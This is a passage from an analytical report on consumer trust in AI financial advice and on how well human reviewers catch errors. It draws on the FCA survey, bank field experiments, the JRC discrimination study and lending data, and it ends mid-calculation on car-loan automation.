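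A human manner seems to build trust only for some questions. *Building Trust in Financial Robo-Advisory and Overcoming Ethical Challenges* (Zarifis and Nunes, 2026) draws on an earlier survey of robo-adviser users by Zarifis and Cheng, in which human-like interaction built trust when users asked vague questions, such as "Am I saving enough?", but not when they asked specific ones, such as the price of a share. Zarifis and Nunes also warn that a badly judged attempt to seem human can come across as creepy.

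A firm that makes its chatbot imitate an agreeable human adviser may also give up one of the advantages of a machine. Bianchi and Brière studied 34,000 savers in French employee savings plans, some of whom could see a robo-adviser's recommendation before deciding whether to subscribe. Savers were more likely to subscribe the further the recommendation was from their existing portfolio. Bianchi and Brière contrast this with earlier research in which human advisers tended to win clients' trust by going along with what clients already wanted.

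### Five areas for building trust

The survey by Zarifis and Cheng identified five areas that affect trust in robo-advisers:

- human oversight,
- transparency and control,
- accuracy and usefulness,
- ease of use and support, and
- human-like interaction, which matters only for vague questions.

Zarifis and Nunes then looked for practical methods in each area, and proposed three for human oversight. First, people can oversee the AI model and the service, for example by posing as customers to test it, reviewing its standing instructions, and handling complaints with empathy instead of treating them as a cost. Second, people can explain advice and processes. After a market crash, for example, a member of staff might write and sign a note to accompany the robo-adviser's recommendations. Third, the firm can communicate regularly with customers outside any particular transaction, telling them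 about the professionals who shape the service and including their names, pictures and office location.

Only the first of these is sure to have someone finding faults. A written explanation may improve a customer's decision if it contains something she needs to know. A photograph of an experienced portfolio manager can raise trust even if the manager has not looked at the portfolios for a year. Zarifis and Nunes say that having a team of humans in the loop does not guarantee a benefit, and that firms need to oversee the AI effectively before they communicate that oversight.

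Their methods in the other areas are similarly mixed. Buttons that let customers pause or undo a decision would make the service safer, and so would testing a model against past market conditions. But they also suggest phrases such as "Let's review this week's performance" to create a feeling of partnership, and they want users to feel that the robo-adviser will pursue agreed goals without needing oversight. A customer who feels that way may stop reading notices about what it has done with her money.

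The evidence for these methods is opinion from inside the industry. Zarifis and Nunes held four online focus groups with 27 professionals from banks and insurers in EU countries, including IT, finance, management and marketing staff. They took notes instead of recording the discussions, and found that the fourth group added nothing significantly different. Such groups can show what practitioners consider feasible. But the researchers did not test the methods on customers, so their study does not show which methods raise trust or by how much. A field experiment at a German savings bank did test a human adviser's involvement on customers.

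### What UK consumers told the FCA

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) covers consumers' views more broadly. The research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults online in April 2026 for the Mills Review. All had a current or savings account for everyday use, and Yonder set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing and confidence with the internet.

One question measured how far people felt that "AI-enabled tools like ChatGPT etc. provide reliable financial information or advice". About 26% answered "somewhat reliable" or "completely reliable", with only 1% choosing the latter. The question was about reliability rather than trust, and it combined information with advice, so the result doesn't show that 26% trust chatbots for financial advice. Someone might consider a chatbot somewhat reliable for explaining what an ISA (a tax-free savings account) is but not want it to choose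 one for them.

Trust varied by task in the survey. Of all respondents, 57% trusted AI tools to explain things clearly and 53% to give useful guidance. Only 20% trusted them to admit when they did not know something, 16% to avoid giving misleading information, and 15% to handle personal data responsibly. This pattern is fairly well calibrated, since language models are best at fluent explanation.

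Yonder also described possible services and asked respondents whether they would use them. Each respondent saw three versions of a service, with increasing autonomy, in one of five areas of personal finance.

| What the AI would do | Would definitely or probably use it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Review accounts or documents and make recommendations | 36% | 52% |
| Act, asking permission each time | 30% | 56% |
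| Act alone within instructions or goals set in advance | 20% | 68% |

In Mills's terms, the customer is an approver in the second version and an observer in the third. One in five people were open to the third, autonomous version, in which AI decides for them within rules they have set and notifies them of each action. Only 4% said they would definitely use it. Interest ranged from 16% for moving money between accounts to 24% for managing insurance. Everyone saw the three versions in the same order, so some people may have rejected the last one partly because it went further than the one they had just considered.

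Wording also affects the answers. Only 13% of respondents were willing to give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, yet 36% would use a service that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. Some of the proposed services would have been hard to run without such access. People may focus on the benefit when a question describes a service, but on the risk when it mentions their data.

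### Using what one does not trust

Despite these doubts, 67% of respondents used AI, and 16% used it for at least one personal finance task. Among the small group who had sought debt advice in the past year, nearly half had used AI to help.

Part of the explanation is that the people who doubt AI are often not the people who use it. Among those who used AI for their finances, 57% rated it as reliable, compared with 26% of everyone. Still, 43% of users did not rate it as reliable.

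Most people who use AI for personal finance don't rely on it completely. Among people who used AI for a personal finance task, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% asked it what to do, while 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. Among those who used it when choosing a financial product, 62% to 80% said they had compared its advice with other information, and 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion, depending on the product.

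An unreliable tool can be worth using if its answers are quick to check. Suppose it takes an hour to find a good savings account from scratch and ten minutes to check one that a chatbot suggests. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, the search takes an average of 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes. The chatbot saves time as long as it is right more than one time in six. This assumes that the check catches every bad suggestion, which is plausible for an interest rate but much less so for a pension.

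People may distrust a chatbot and still prefer it to a human adviser they cannot afford or a call centre that keeps them waiting. In the FCA survey, 31% of AI users said one benefit was not having to discuss money troubles with another person. Bianchi and Brière cite research by Brenner and Meyll, which found that robo-advisers reduced American investors' demand for human advice, mainly among those who feared fraud or conflicts of interest from advisers.

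Regular users who are not sceptical are the more worrying group. About 21% of consumers used AI at least monthly and trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them. Of this group, 63% considered it a reliable source of financial information or advice, compared with 27% of other regular users. They were also more likely to be open to an autonomous service (51% against 21%) and to think they could complain if AI advice went wrong (39% against 18%).

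That last belief is wrong when the advice comes from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. When asked what they could do if investment advice from either of these tools went wrong, 40% of all respondents correctly said they had no formal route to redress, 21% chose at least one route that does not exist, and the rest did not know. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% chose a route that does not exist. These users may be taking risks they would avoid if they knew they would bear the loss alone.

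### After an error

When a customer catches a mistake, it can be reasonable for her trust to fall quickly and recover slowly. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her bank's chatbot is a good one, which is wrong 2% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is a poor one, which is wrong 20% of the time. After one error, the chance that it is a good one is

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 29%

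She would then need 12 correct answers in a row, each of which she could verify, to be at least as confident as she was before. This might take a fortnight with a chatbot she uses every day. But she may seek pension advice only once in ten years, so she will never see enough answers.

The same arithmetic applies to a human adviser, so it does not explain why Dietvorst and colleagues' participants punished algorithms more. They may have assumed that a person who makes a mistake will take more care next time, while software will repeat it. Uncorrected software often does, but that was a poor reason to reject an algorithm they had just seen outperform the human even with its mistakes.

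Researchers know less about how trust recovers. Dzindolet's experiments suggest that an explanation helps, and later studies by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people will accept an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it. In Maier and colleagues' game, the average share of money given to the AI rose by about 4.5 percentage points over the 30 turns, even though the AI kept failing. Once players had raised the AI's share, they were less likely to cut it on the next turn than a simulated player choosing at random. But the players were risking a few dollars, and none of these studies followed customers of a real financial service after it had cost them money.

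Some people keep trusting a machine when they shouldn't. Bianchi and Brière describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a robot guided people during a simulated emergency. Half of the participants had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier, yet every one of them followed it. A bank customer who receives an urgent fraud warning at midnight may be in a similar position, with little time to think and nobody else to ask.

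A firm can also win back trust without fixing the fault. Hello Digit might have persuaded some customers who left after an overdraft to return by clearly explaining how its algorithm had misjudged their bills. But unless it also widened the algorithm's safety margin, those customers would have risked another overdraft.

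## What a human adviser's involvement does to reliance

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers act differently on the same recommendation when told that a banker had the final say than when told that it came from software. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which in 2021 was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans. Bankers first produced advice on such loans with help from an AI. Customers then received advice and made decisions that could pay out real money.

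### What the bankers added

The researchers used real loans with known outcomes from an online lending platform. They trained a neural network on about a million such loans to estimate a borrower's chance of default from seven facts: the loan's size, length, interest rate, monthly instalment and purpose, and the borrower's income and occupation. On loans outside its training data, the network correctly predicted 73% of the time whether the borrower would default.

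In the experiment, an investor who lent €100 at a yearly interest rate *r* for *t* years got back 100(1 + *r*)ᵗ if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower defaulted. The AI recommended a loan when the expected payoff was better than keeping the €100, that is, when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)ᵗ > 1

where *p* is the estimated chance of default. A three-year loan at 10% returns €133 if repaid, so the AI would recommend it only if *p* was below about 25%. The AI also gave each loan one of the bank's seven risk ratings, from "extremely low" to "extremely high".

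Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24, using the same seven facts. They gave a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the AI's rating (but not its recommendation) and could change both answers. To encourage care, the researchers drew two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one. The bankers spent about a minute on each loan.

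The bankers' recommendations matched the AI's about 58% of the time before they saw its rating and 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's. If bankers and AI were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But with so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. A large gain was unlikely because the bankers had no information about the borrowers beyond what the AI had.

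### The mistakes they caught and made

The researchers picked ten of the 24 loans at random to show to customers. The "banker with AI" advice on each loan was the most common answer among the bankers who had seen the AI's rating. The AI and the bankers were each right on seven of the ten. The table shows the four loans on which at least one was wrong.

| Loan | AI's advice | Bankers' advice after seeing the AI's rating | Outcome | What €100 became |
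|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't invest | Don't invest | Repaid | €231 |
| 5 | Invest | Invest | Defaulted | €0 |
| 8 | Invest | Don't invest | Repaid | €173 |
| 9 | Don't invest | Invest | Repaid | €210 |

The bankers corrected one of the AI's three mistakes, on loan 9, but left those on loans 1 and 5. They also made a new mistake on loan 8, one of the seven loans on which the AI's recommendation was correct. They therefore ended with three mistakes, the same number as the AI.

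Loan 5 was the only mistake that cost an investor her stake. The bankers recommended it even though they raised its risk rating from "low" to "high", which on the bank's scale means a 60% to 80% chance of default. At that risk, the expected payoff on €100 was €53 at most. The rating and the recommendation may conflict because the most common answer to each came from different bankers.

These are mistakes only in hindsight, because a loan with a 20% chance of default can be a good investment and still default. Ten loans are also too few to show whether the bankers or the AI had better judgement.

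### What the customers did

Research assistants recruited 137 customers at two of the bank's branches in October and November 2021. For each of the ten loans, a customer had €100 to invest or keep, and decided once without advice and once with it. At least one customer in ten would win a draw and receive the payoff from one of their twenty decisions. The researchers excluded seven people who had given the same answer throughout, leaving 130.

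They randomly assigned customers to one of three descriptions of the adviser:

- 45 customers received the AI's advice, described as coming from an AI.
- 42 received the bankers' advice, described as coming from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and made the final decision.
- 43 received the same bankers' advice, described as coming from a bank manager, with no mention of AI.

Customers never met the banker, whose involvement was just words on a screen.

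On four of the loans, the AI and the bankers gave the same rating and recommendation. Customers followed the advice in their final decisions on these loans 79.2% of the time when told it came from a banker with AI, and 68.3% when told it came from an AI. In a regression that adjusts for age, attitude to risk and customers' first decisions, the estimated effect is 15.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 25. The regression uses all ten loans but gives each combination of loan and advice its own baseline, so the comparison between the two descriptions still depends on the four loans with identical advice.

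The effect was 21.3 points for loans the adviser had rated riskier and 9.4 points for the rest. Only the first figure is statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the effects differ, because the two estimates are only about 1.4 standard errors apart, assuming they are independent.

Yang and colleagues also report that customers earned 44.9% more when the advice came from a banker with AI, and describe this as a gain in welfare. But the advice on all four shared loans happened to be right, with two borrowers repaying and two defaulting, so customers who followed it more closely were bound to do better. The researchers also measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, where losing all €100 counts for far more than missing some interest. The percentage therefore mostly reflects customers avoiding the two loans that defaulted. In euros, if 21 more customers in every 100 turn down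 a loan that then defaults, the average saving is €21 per customer.

Across all ten loans and all three groups, the average payoff fell from €115.15 before the advice to €110.82 after it. Both advisers had steered customers away from loan 1, which more than doubled the investor's money. Payoffs also varied less after the advice, which a cautious investor might prefer. Consumers most need protection when advice is bad, but the field experiment does not show how a banker's name affects reliance in that case.

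### Central and peripheral persuasion

Yang and colleagues explain the extra reliance with a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986. People persuaded by the central route weigh the content of a message, such as whether it is accurate and consistent. People persuaded by the peripheral route respond to something else, such as how the source makes them feel. A customer takes the central route if she follows a banker because she expects the banker to catch the AI's mistakes, and the peripheral route if she does so because she feels more comfortable with a person involved. Both can happen at once, but the peripheral route tends to matter more when people are unsure.

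The third group of customers, who heard only about a banker, helps distinguish the two explanations. If customers relied on "banker with AI" because they expected the combination to give better advice, they should have relied on it more than on "banker" alone. Instead, reliance was 5.4 points lower when the description mentioned the AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that customers expected better advice from the combination, and suggests that the banker's presence itself reassured them.

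But customers might also have relied equally on the two because they thought bankers were better than AI at judging loans, which would be central persuasion. Both descriptions that mentioned a bank manager also gave customers another reason to prefer the banker, by saying the manager's commission gave no incentive to mislead them. The description of the AI didn't mention incentives. A customer who considered this difference was weighing evidence about the adviser.

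The researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 to deal with these problems. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. Everyone saw the same ten loans and the same advice from the bankers, but it was described to some as coming from an AI and to others as coming from a banker who had used AI. The two descriptions were similar in length and didn't mention commission, and both groups learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it 71% of the time when it was described as a banker's and 65% when it was described as an AI's. After adjustments, the effect was 7.1 percentage points, less than half the effect at the bank, though the two estimates are not significantly different.

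Before learning who their adviser was, participants estimated how often each kind of adviser would be right. Their estimates were 65% for bankers, 69% for AI, and 76% for a banker using AI. But those who expected more from a banker using AI were not significantly more likely to follow the advice.

The researchers also measured emotional trust by asking whether participants felt comfortable and content relying on their adviser. A banker's involvement raised emotional trust among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more. The gain in emotional trust accounted for about 4 points of extra reliance among unsure participants and none among confident ones.

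Reassurance is the best explanation so far, but the evidence for it has gaps. Adjusting for emotional trust only reduced the effect of the banker's involvement from 7.1 points to 5.9, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Participants reported their feelings after making their decisions, so they may have become comfortable with the advice because they had followed it, rather than followed it because they were comfortable. They also answered the questions about trust in the adviser's expertise inconsistently, so central persuasion is harder to rule out.

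Three of the ten recommendations in the online experiment were wrong, all of them among the six loans with higher risk ratings. A banker's involvement had a larger effect on those six loans (8.9 points) than on the rest (3.7 points, not significant). Yang and colleagues split their results by risk but not by whether the advice was right, so it is unclear whether the banker's involvement led people into mistakes. There is no sign that it made them better at spotting bad advice.

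The findings may also not apply elsewhere. The main comparison involved 87 customers at two nearby branches, and people who visit a branch may like bankers more than app users do. The customers were investing money the researchers had given them. The AI was a 2021 model that used seven facts, and the customers made their decisions before ChatGPT existed. The 2024 experiment suggests that the effect persisted after ChatGPT's release, though it may be weaker. A newer study by Hermann and Alberhasky is consistent with this. It found that people are more willing to trust an AI when it supports a human adviser, as reported in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026).

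### More trust, less reliance

*In Design and Humans we Trust*, a study by Breuer, Breuer and Renerken from the savings banks' college in Bonn and RWTH Aachen University, reached a different result with a live human adviser. The 219 participants, mostly students with an average age of 26, divided an imaginary €50,000 among shares or funds and a risk-free investment, and their pay depended on how the portfolio performed. They made each decision first without advice and then with a robo-adviser's recommendation. For 135 of them, the recommendation appeared on the screen. The other 84 received it on a video call with a bank employee, who shared the screen, read out the software's proposal and said it was what he or she would recommend. The employee did not mention that the software alone had produced it.

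The study measured how much people discounted the advice. Each participant's score was the distance between her final portfolio and the recommendation, divided by the distance between her first portfolio and the recommendation. A score of 0 means that she adopted the recommendation in full, and 1 typically means that she ignored it, which is the reverse of Logg and colleagues' measure of reliance. The average score was about 0.66, so participants generally gave more weight to their own first choice than to the advice.

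The employee's presence raised trust by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. In the study's model, the chance that an average participant would report one of the two highest levels of trust rose from 38% to 61%. People who trusted the adviser more also discounted the advice less. But the employee's presence also had a larger, opposite effect, so overall participants discounted the advice by 16.3 percentage points more when a human delivered it.

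Breuer and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion, people's wish to avoid the hurt of being let down by someone they trusted. As evidence, they note that people advised by a human put 53% of their money into risky investments, compared with 59% for those advised by software alone, and that participants who disliked uncertainty discounted human advice the most. But they did not measure fear of betrayal directly, and participants may instead have become more cautious because someone was watching.

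The 16.3-point estimate is also sensitive to how it is calculated. It applies to a participant who scored zero on the study's scale of uncertainty avoidance. The average score was −51, at which the estimated difference is about 11 points. Without adjustments for personality and cultural attitudes, the difference was only 4.3 points and not statistically significant. Such adjustments would have mattered less with random assignment, but Breuer and colleagues compared two separate experiments, and the two groups of participants may have differed from the start.

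The two studies differ in too many ways to show when a human adviser raises reliance and when one lowers it. The savings bank's customers had an average age of 45, read about a banker they never met, and accepted or rejected one loan at a time. The students faced a live adviser and could adjust a whole portfolio. A bank that only surveyed the students about trust would have concluded that the adviser made its advice more persuasive, but the students' investments suggest no increase in reliance and perhaps a fall. The savings bank's customers earned more when a banker was involved because they followed the advice more closely, not because the banker made it more accurate. The students' portfolios earned slightly more for their risk when a human delivered the advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

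### Advertising a human who adds only reassurance

A bank might find in its own tests that its advisers do not affect the accuracy of its AI's recommendations, but that mentioning the advisers makes customers follow the recommendations more often. Whether the bank should then mention them is an ethical question that the experiments cannot answer.

One argument for telling customers that a human adviser is involved is that good advice doesn't help a customer who rejects it. Renerken (2025), in *From Advice to Action*, makes this point about investment advice in general, and warns that inexperienced investors who reject advice may go back to making systematic errors. If a saver would leave her pension in cash for twenty years out of algorithm aversion, but would invest it sensibly if she knew a banker was involved, telling her about the banker helps her. The statement is also true, and she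 may value the comfort for its own sake. Yang and colleagues decided against a fourth group that would receive the bankers' advice without being told about the bankers, because concealing who had the final say might be unethical, although they did conceal the AI's part from the third group.

The argument against is that a customer who hears that a banker made the final decision will reasonably assume someone has checked the advice. If the check doesn't improve the advice, a true statement has misled her. The bank benefits from her reliance whether the advice is right or wrong, and the reassurance seems to work best on people who are unsure, who are also the least able to judge for themselves. HEC Paris, the business school where Yang works, quotes her as saying that a human in the loop "can be a strategic advantage". A bank that gives poor advice can gain this advantage too, and her paper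 warns that human involvement may encourage people to rely on advice too much.

"A banker makes the final decision" sounds like a description of a safeguard, so the bank should be able to show that the banker's role is one, or else make clear that it isn't. A smart-looking branch and polite staff also make customers more willing to accept advice without improving the advice, and few people think this is wrong. But customers don't usually take these as evidence that someone has checked their investments.

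One way to judge such a statement is to ask whether customers would still be reassured if they knew exactly what the person did. The description in the savings bank experiment does badly on this test. According to it, the bank manager could combine expertise with the AI's information "to provide a more accurate risk assessment and investment recommendation". But the first stage had shown no gain in accuracy, and the bankers had spent about a minute on each loan. A bank that sold a service in those words would be misleading its customers, even though the bankers were real and did have the final say. The bank could instead write, "A banker reviews each recommendation and can change it. In our tests, this did not make the advice more accurate." If customers still preferred the service, the bank could fairly offer it. If they then relied on it no more than on AI alone, their extra reliance had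 depended on a false belief.

Even honest wording can harm customers if it leads them to rely on poor advice. As with a friendlier design, if reliance rises equally on right and wrong recommendations, customers benefit only if the gains outweigh the losses. When 70% of the recommendations are right, following a wrong one must cost less than about 2.3 times what following a right one gains. Before advertising its bankers, a firm could test their effect with play money. It would show customers recommendations it knows to be right or wrong, with and without a banker's name. If the name raised acceptance of the wrong ones as much as the right ones, the firm would have good reason to leave the name off its riskiest products.

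The bank can also advertise what its staff actually provide, such as a named adviser customers can call, with the authority to stop a trade or correct a mistake. Customers benefit from knowing this even if the adviser picks loans no better than the AI.

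## Whether human reviewers catch harmful errors

The German savings bank's 27 bankers corrected one of their AI's three mistakes and added one of their own, but ten loans are too few to show whether reviewers generally help. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a much larger experiment in 2023 with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some of them got advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

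### A discriminatory AI and a "fair" one

The JRC first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As borrowers, they each received 100 points, which the JRC tripled to 300, and decided how many to pay back. They did not have to repay any, but on average they returned 108.

The researchers used these results to train two AI systems for lending and two for hiring. The "generic" systems predicted an applicant's performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality, which lowered the lending system's measured accuracy from 92% to 85%. The "fair" lending system still preferred applicants who were young and had high incomes.

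Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the professionals to work without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The AI graded applicants on each characteristic and overall. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed better.

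The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. By that standard, effective reviewers would have ignored the generic AI's grades for gender and nationality and made choices no more biased than those made with the fair AI.

The professionals followed the fair and generic AI systems equally often. Without AI, they favoured women by about 4 percentage points. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI and reversed in favour of men when they used the generic one, according to a conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians. The longer report is less clear about the reversal on gender,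 since one passage says only that the bias against men shrank.

### The lending results

The bankers and the hiring staff behaved differently even without AI. The bankers showed no bias by gender, nationality or age, and gave extra weight to income, which the hiring staff disregarded. Gaudeul and colleagues combine the two professions when measuring the AI's effect on discrimination, so their results don't show how much the generic AI biased lending. They do separate the professions when measuring how well the chosen applicants performed.

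| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid if bankers had followed the AI | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums completed | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums completed if hiring staff had followed the AI | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without help, the bankers chose borrowers no better than chance, and the AI did not improve their choices. They would have received about 10 more points per loan by following the generic AI's recommendations. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants, which they acknowledge may overstate how well the models work. The bankers also had little reason to study the grades closely, because they were paid for only one of their 12 choices, and 10 points were worth 43 cents.

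### Equally often, but not often

The JRC team's two short accounts of the experiment seem to conflict. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) says that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed to be fair.

When the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the widest gap in the experiment, professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Both kinds of AI therefore had an equally weak influence. But the professionals' own gender bias was also small, so even a weak influence changed the pattern of their choices.

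Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they had observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI constantly, but they did not aim their overrides at its faults. In the notation used earlier, a reviewer catches a share *c* of a model's errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct results. If he overrides both at the same rate, *c* equals *w*, and the condition for review to reduce errors becomes

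*e* > 1 − *e*, or *e* > ½

A reviewer who overrides correct recommendations as often as incorrect ones helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Green's review of earlier studies found a similar problem, with people deferring to bad recommendations and overriding good ones.

The professionals may not have been trying to prevent discrimination. The researchers paid them for performance, and the generic AI's advice was worth more than the fair AI's. Many employers reward staff in a similar way, and the 13 participants who gave follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair. Participants rated the two systems as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to follow its recommendations, so a bank could not have found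 out who relied on it by asking.

### Larger errors, smaller corrections

The JRC's professionals could only choose between two applicants. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) instead tested whether people can correct an estimate by the right amount. In autumn 2021 they asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American high-school pupils' percentile ranks in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background, region and favourite subject, and could choose to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had selected estimates that were almost identical, and told participants that both sources were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles.

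Participants chose whether to use estimates from a model or from another person. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it as much as they liked. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates and 73% when they could. Allowing human adjustments therefore increased use of the model, but the adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Participants also stayed closer to the model's estimates than to the other person's, a sign of automation bias. Predictions that started from the model's estimates were slightly less accurate than those that started from a person's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

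Participants were also less likely to change an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and when they did change an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it by less.

A likely reason why the adjustments did not help is that participants had no information beyond what the model had. Suppose the model's estimates are right on average for pupils with a given profile, but typically miss by *s* percentiles in one direction or the other. A reviewer who sees only the profile can't tell whether a particular pupil did better or worse than the estimate. If she moves the estimate by *d* percentiles, her average squared error becomes

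*s*² + *d*²

which is always more than *s*² unless she leaves the estimate alone. If *s* is 18, an adjustment of 10 percentiles raises the typical error to about 20.6 (the square root of 424). She can improve on the model only if it is poorly estimated, or if she knows something about the pupil that isn't in the profile.

The same reasoning may explain why participants left the largest errors uncorrected. A model makes its worst mistakes on people whose recorded facts are misleading, such as a pupil who names maths as her favourite subject and has taken advanced classes but does badly in the test. A high estimate looks sensible to a reviewer who has only those facts.

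The task partly resembles lending, since a loan officer also predicts an outcome from a short profile with a model's estimate beside it, and will not learn for months or years whether the prediction was right. But most of the participants were students predicting results in a foreign school system. They could not contact pupils or teachers for more information, and their answers did not affect any pupil. In a blog post also called *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova say the balance between uptake and accuracy is likely to depend on the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can understand the information the system used. Their result is therefore most relevant to a loan officer who only rereads the model's inputs.

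### Why reviewers miss errors

Even a reviewer who is trying hard can't catch an error without the necessary information, as when the loan officer's screen leaves out the name attached to the porter's missed payment. But reviewers also miss errors that they have enough information to find.

One reason reviewers miss harmful errors is automation bias. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases and received support from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgement. Incorrect support affected their decisions. Although the study used criminal cases rather than loan applications, the result suggests that a wrong recommendation can lead reviewers to make mistakes they might not have made alone.

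A reliable system can make reviewers more likely to miss errors, because its faults are rare. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business as saying that people "just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks". He argues that a reviewer's attention drifts if every check finds nothing wrong. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in the same article, adds that experts work quickly by recognising patterns, so they can accept an output with the right structure and a professional tone without examining it closely.

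Boredom is only part of the problem, since rare faults also make a reviewer's doubts less likely to be justified. The share of his overrides that are correct is

*e* × *c* / (*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*)

The loan officer in the earlier example caught half of the model's errors and wrongly overturned 5% of its correct results. When the model got 8% of cases wrong, about 47% of his overrides were right. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, then at the same rates he catches 5 errors in 1,000 applications and wrongly overturns about 50 correct results, so only one override in eleven is right. If his manager shows him these figures, he will reasonably override less often, and may then miss more of the remaining errors.

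He usually won't see such figures, and the feedback he does get is one-sided. If he overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank's records show the default beside his name, but if he confirms a wrongful refusal, nobody at the bank learns that the applicant would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to confirm refusals, even if he reviews each one carefully. The professionals the JRC interviewed also complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been correct.

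Workload limits even a motivated reviewer, as with the analyst who had ten seconds for each refusal. In Hall's extreme hypothetical example, an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank that bought the agent to save money will be tempted to shorten that review.

The information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to the safety of their AI. Automation bias was chosen by 34%, misaligned incentives by 27% and a lack of skills by 21%. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that these factors are connected, because people with an incentive to work fast will probably defer to the AI. The survey measured bankers' concerns, not how many errors their reviewers miss.

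Reviewers' own prejudices can also lead them to miss harmful errors or add new ones. In the JRC experiment, professionals working without AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. They also had limited insight into their preferences. Just over half said they would favour men, but without AI they chose women slightly more often.

Gaudeul and colleagues also found that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But their preferences influenced their choices no more with an AI than without one, which is evidence against the fear that people would use an AI's grades to discriminate more precisely. The generic AI shifted men's choices against women more than it shifted women's choices. The report contradicts itself about whether Germans or Italians were more easily swayed.

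### Car loans during the pandemic

These experiments involved small payments, and participants mostly had the same information as the AI. Lending records show how staff perform with real loans and more information. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), an unpublished paper by a University of Kentucky researcher, uses such records to test whether human underwriters, the staff who decide on applications, protect lenders when conditions suddenly change and models trained on past data stop working.

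For most American car loans, the dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders. Each lender's software approves it, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst. Analysts receive applications that fall outside the limits for automatic approval or contain inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. An analyst can call the dealer to resolve the discrepancy. She may also notice that an applicant's stated income is implausibly high for his job, or that an old bankruptcy is still lowering the credit score of someone whose finances have recovered.

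The analyst assesses the application independently, without seeing everything that led the software to its result. Khoei's study therefore compares human and software decisions, rather than measuring how often people spot mistakes in a model's output.

Lenders tend to send riskier applications to analysts, so simply comparing default rates would be unfair to the analysts. Khoei instead used credit scores at which two lenders, the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, abruptly relied more on software. At Nissan, the share of automated loans jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720; at Volkswagen, by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. Borrowers just above and just below these scores should be very similar, so a jump in defaults at the same score can show the effect of automation.

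Suppose automation is 10 points more common just above a threshold, and loans there default 1 point more often than the general trend would predict. If nothing else changes at the threshold, the extra defaults must come from the tenth of loans that switched from an analyst to software. Automation therefore raised the default rate among those loans by

1 / 0.10 = 10 points

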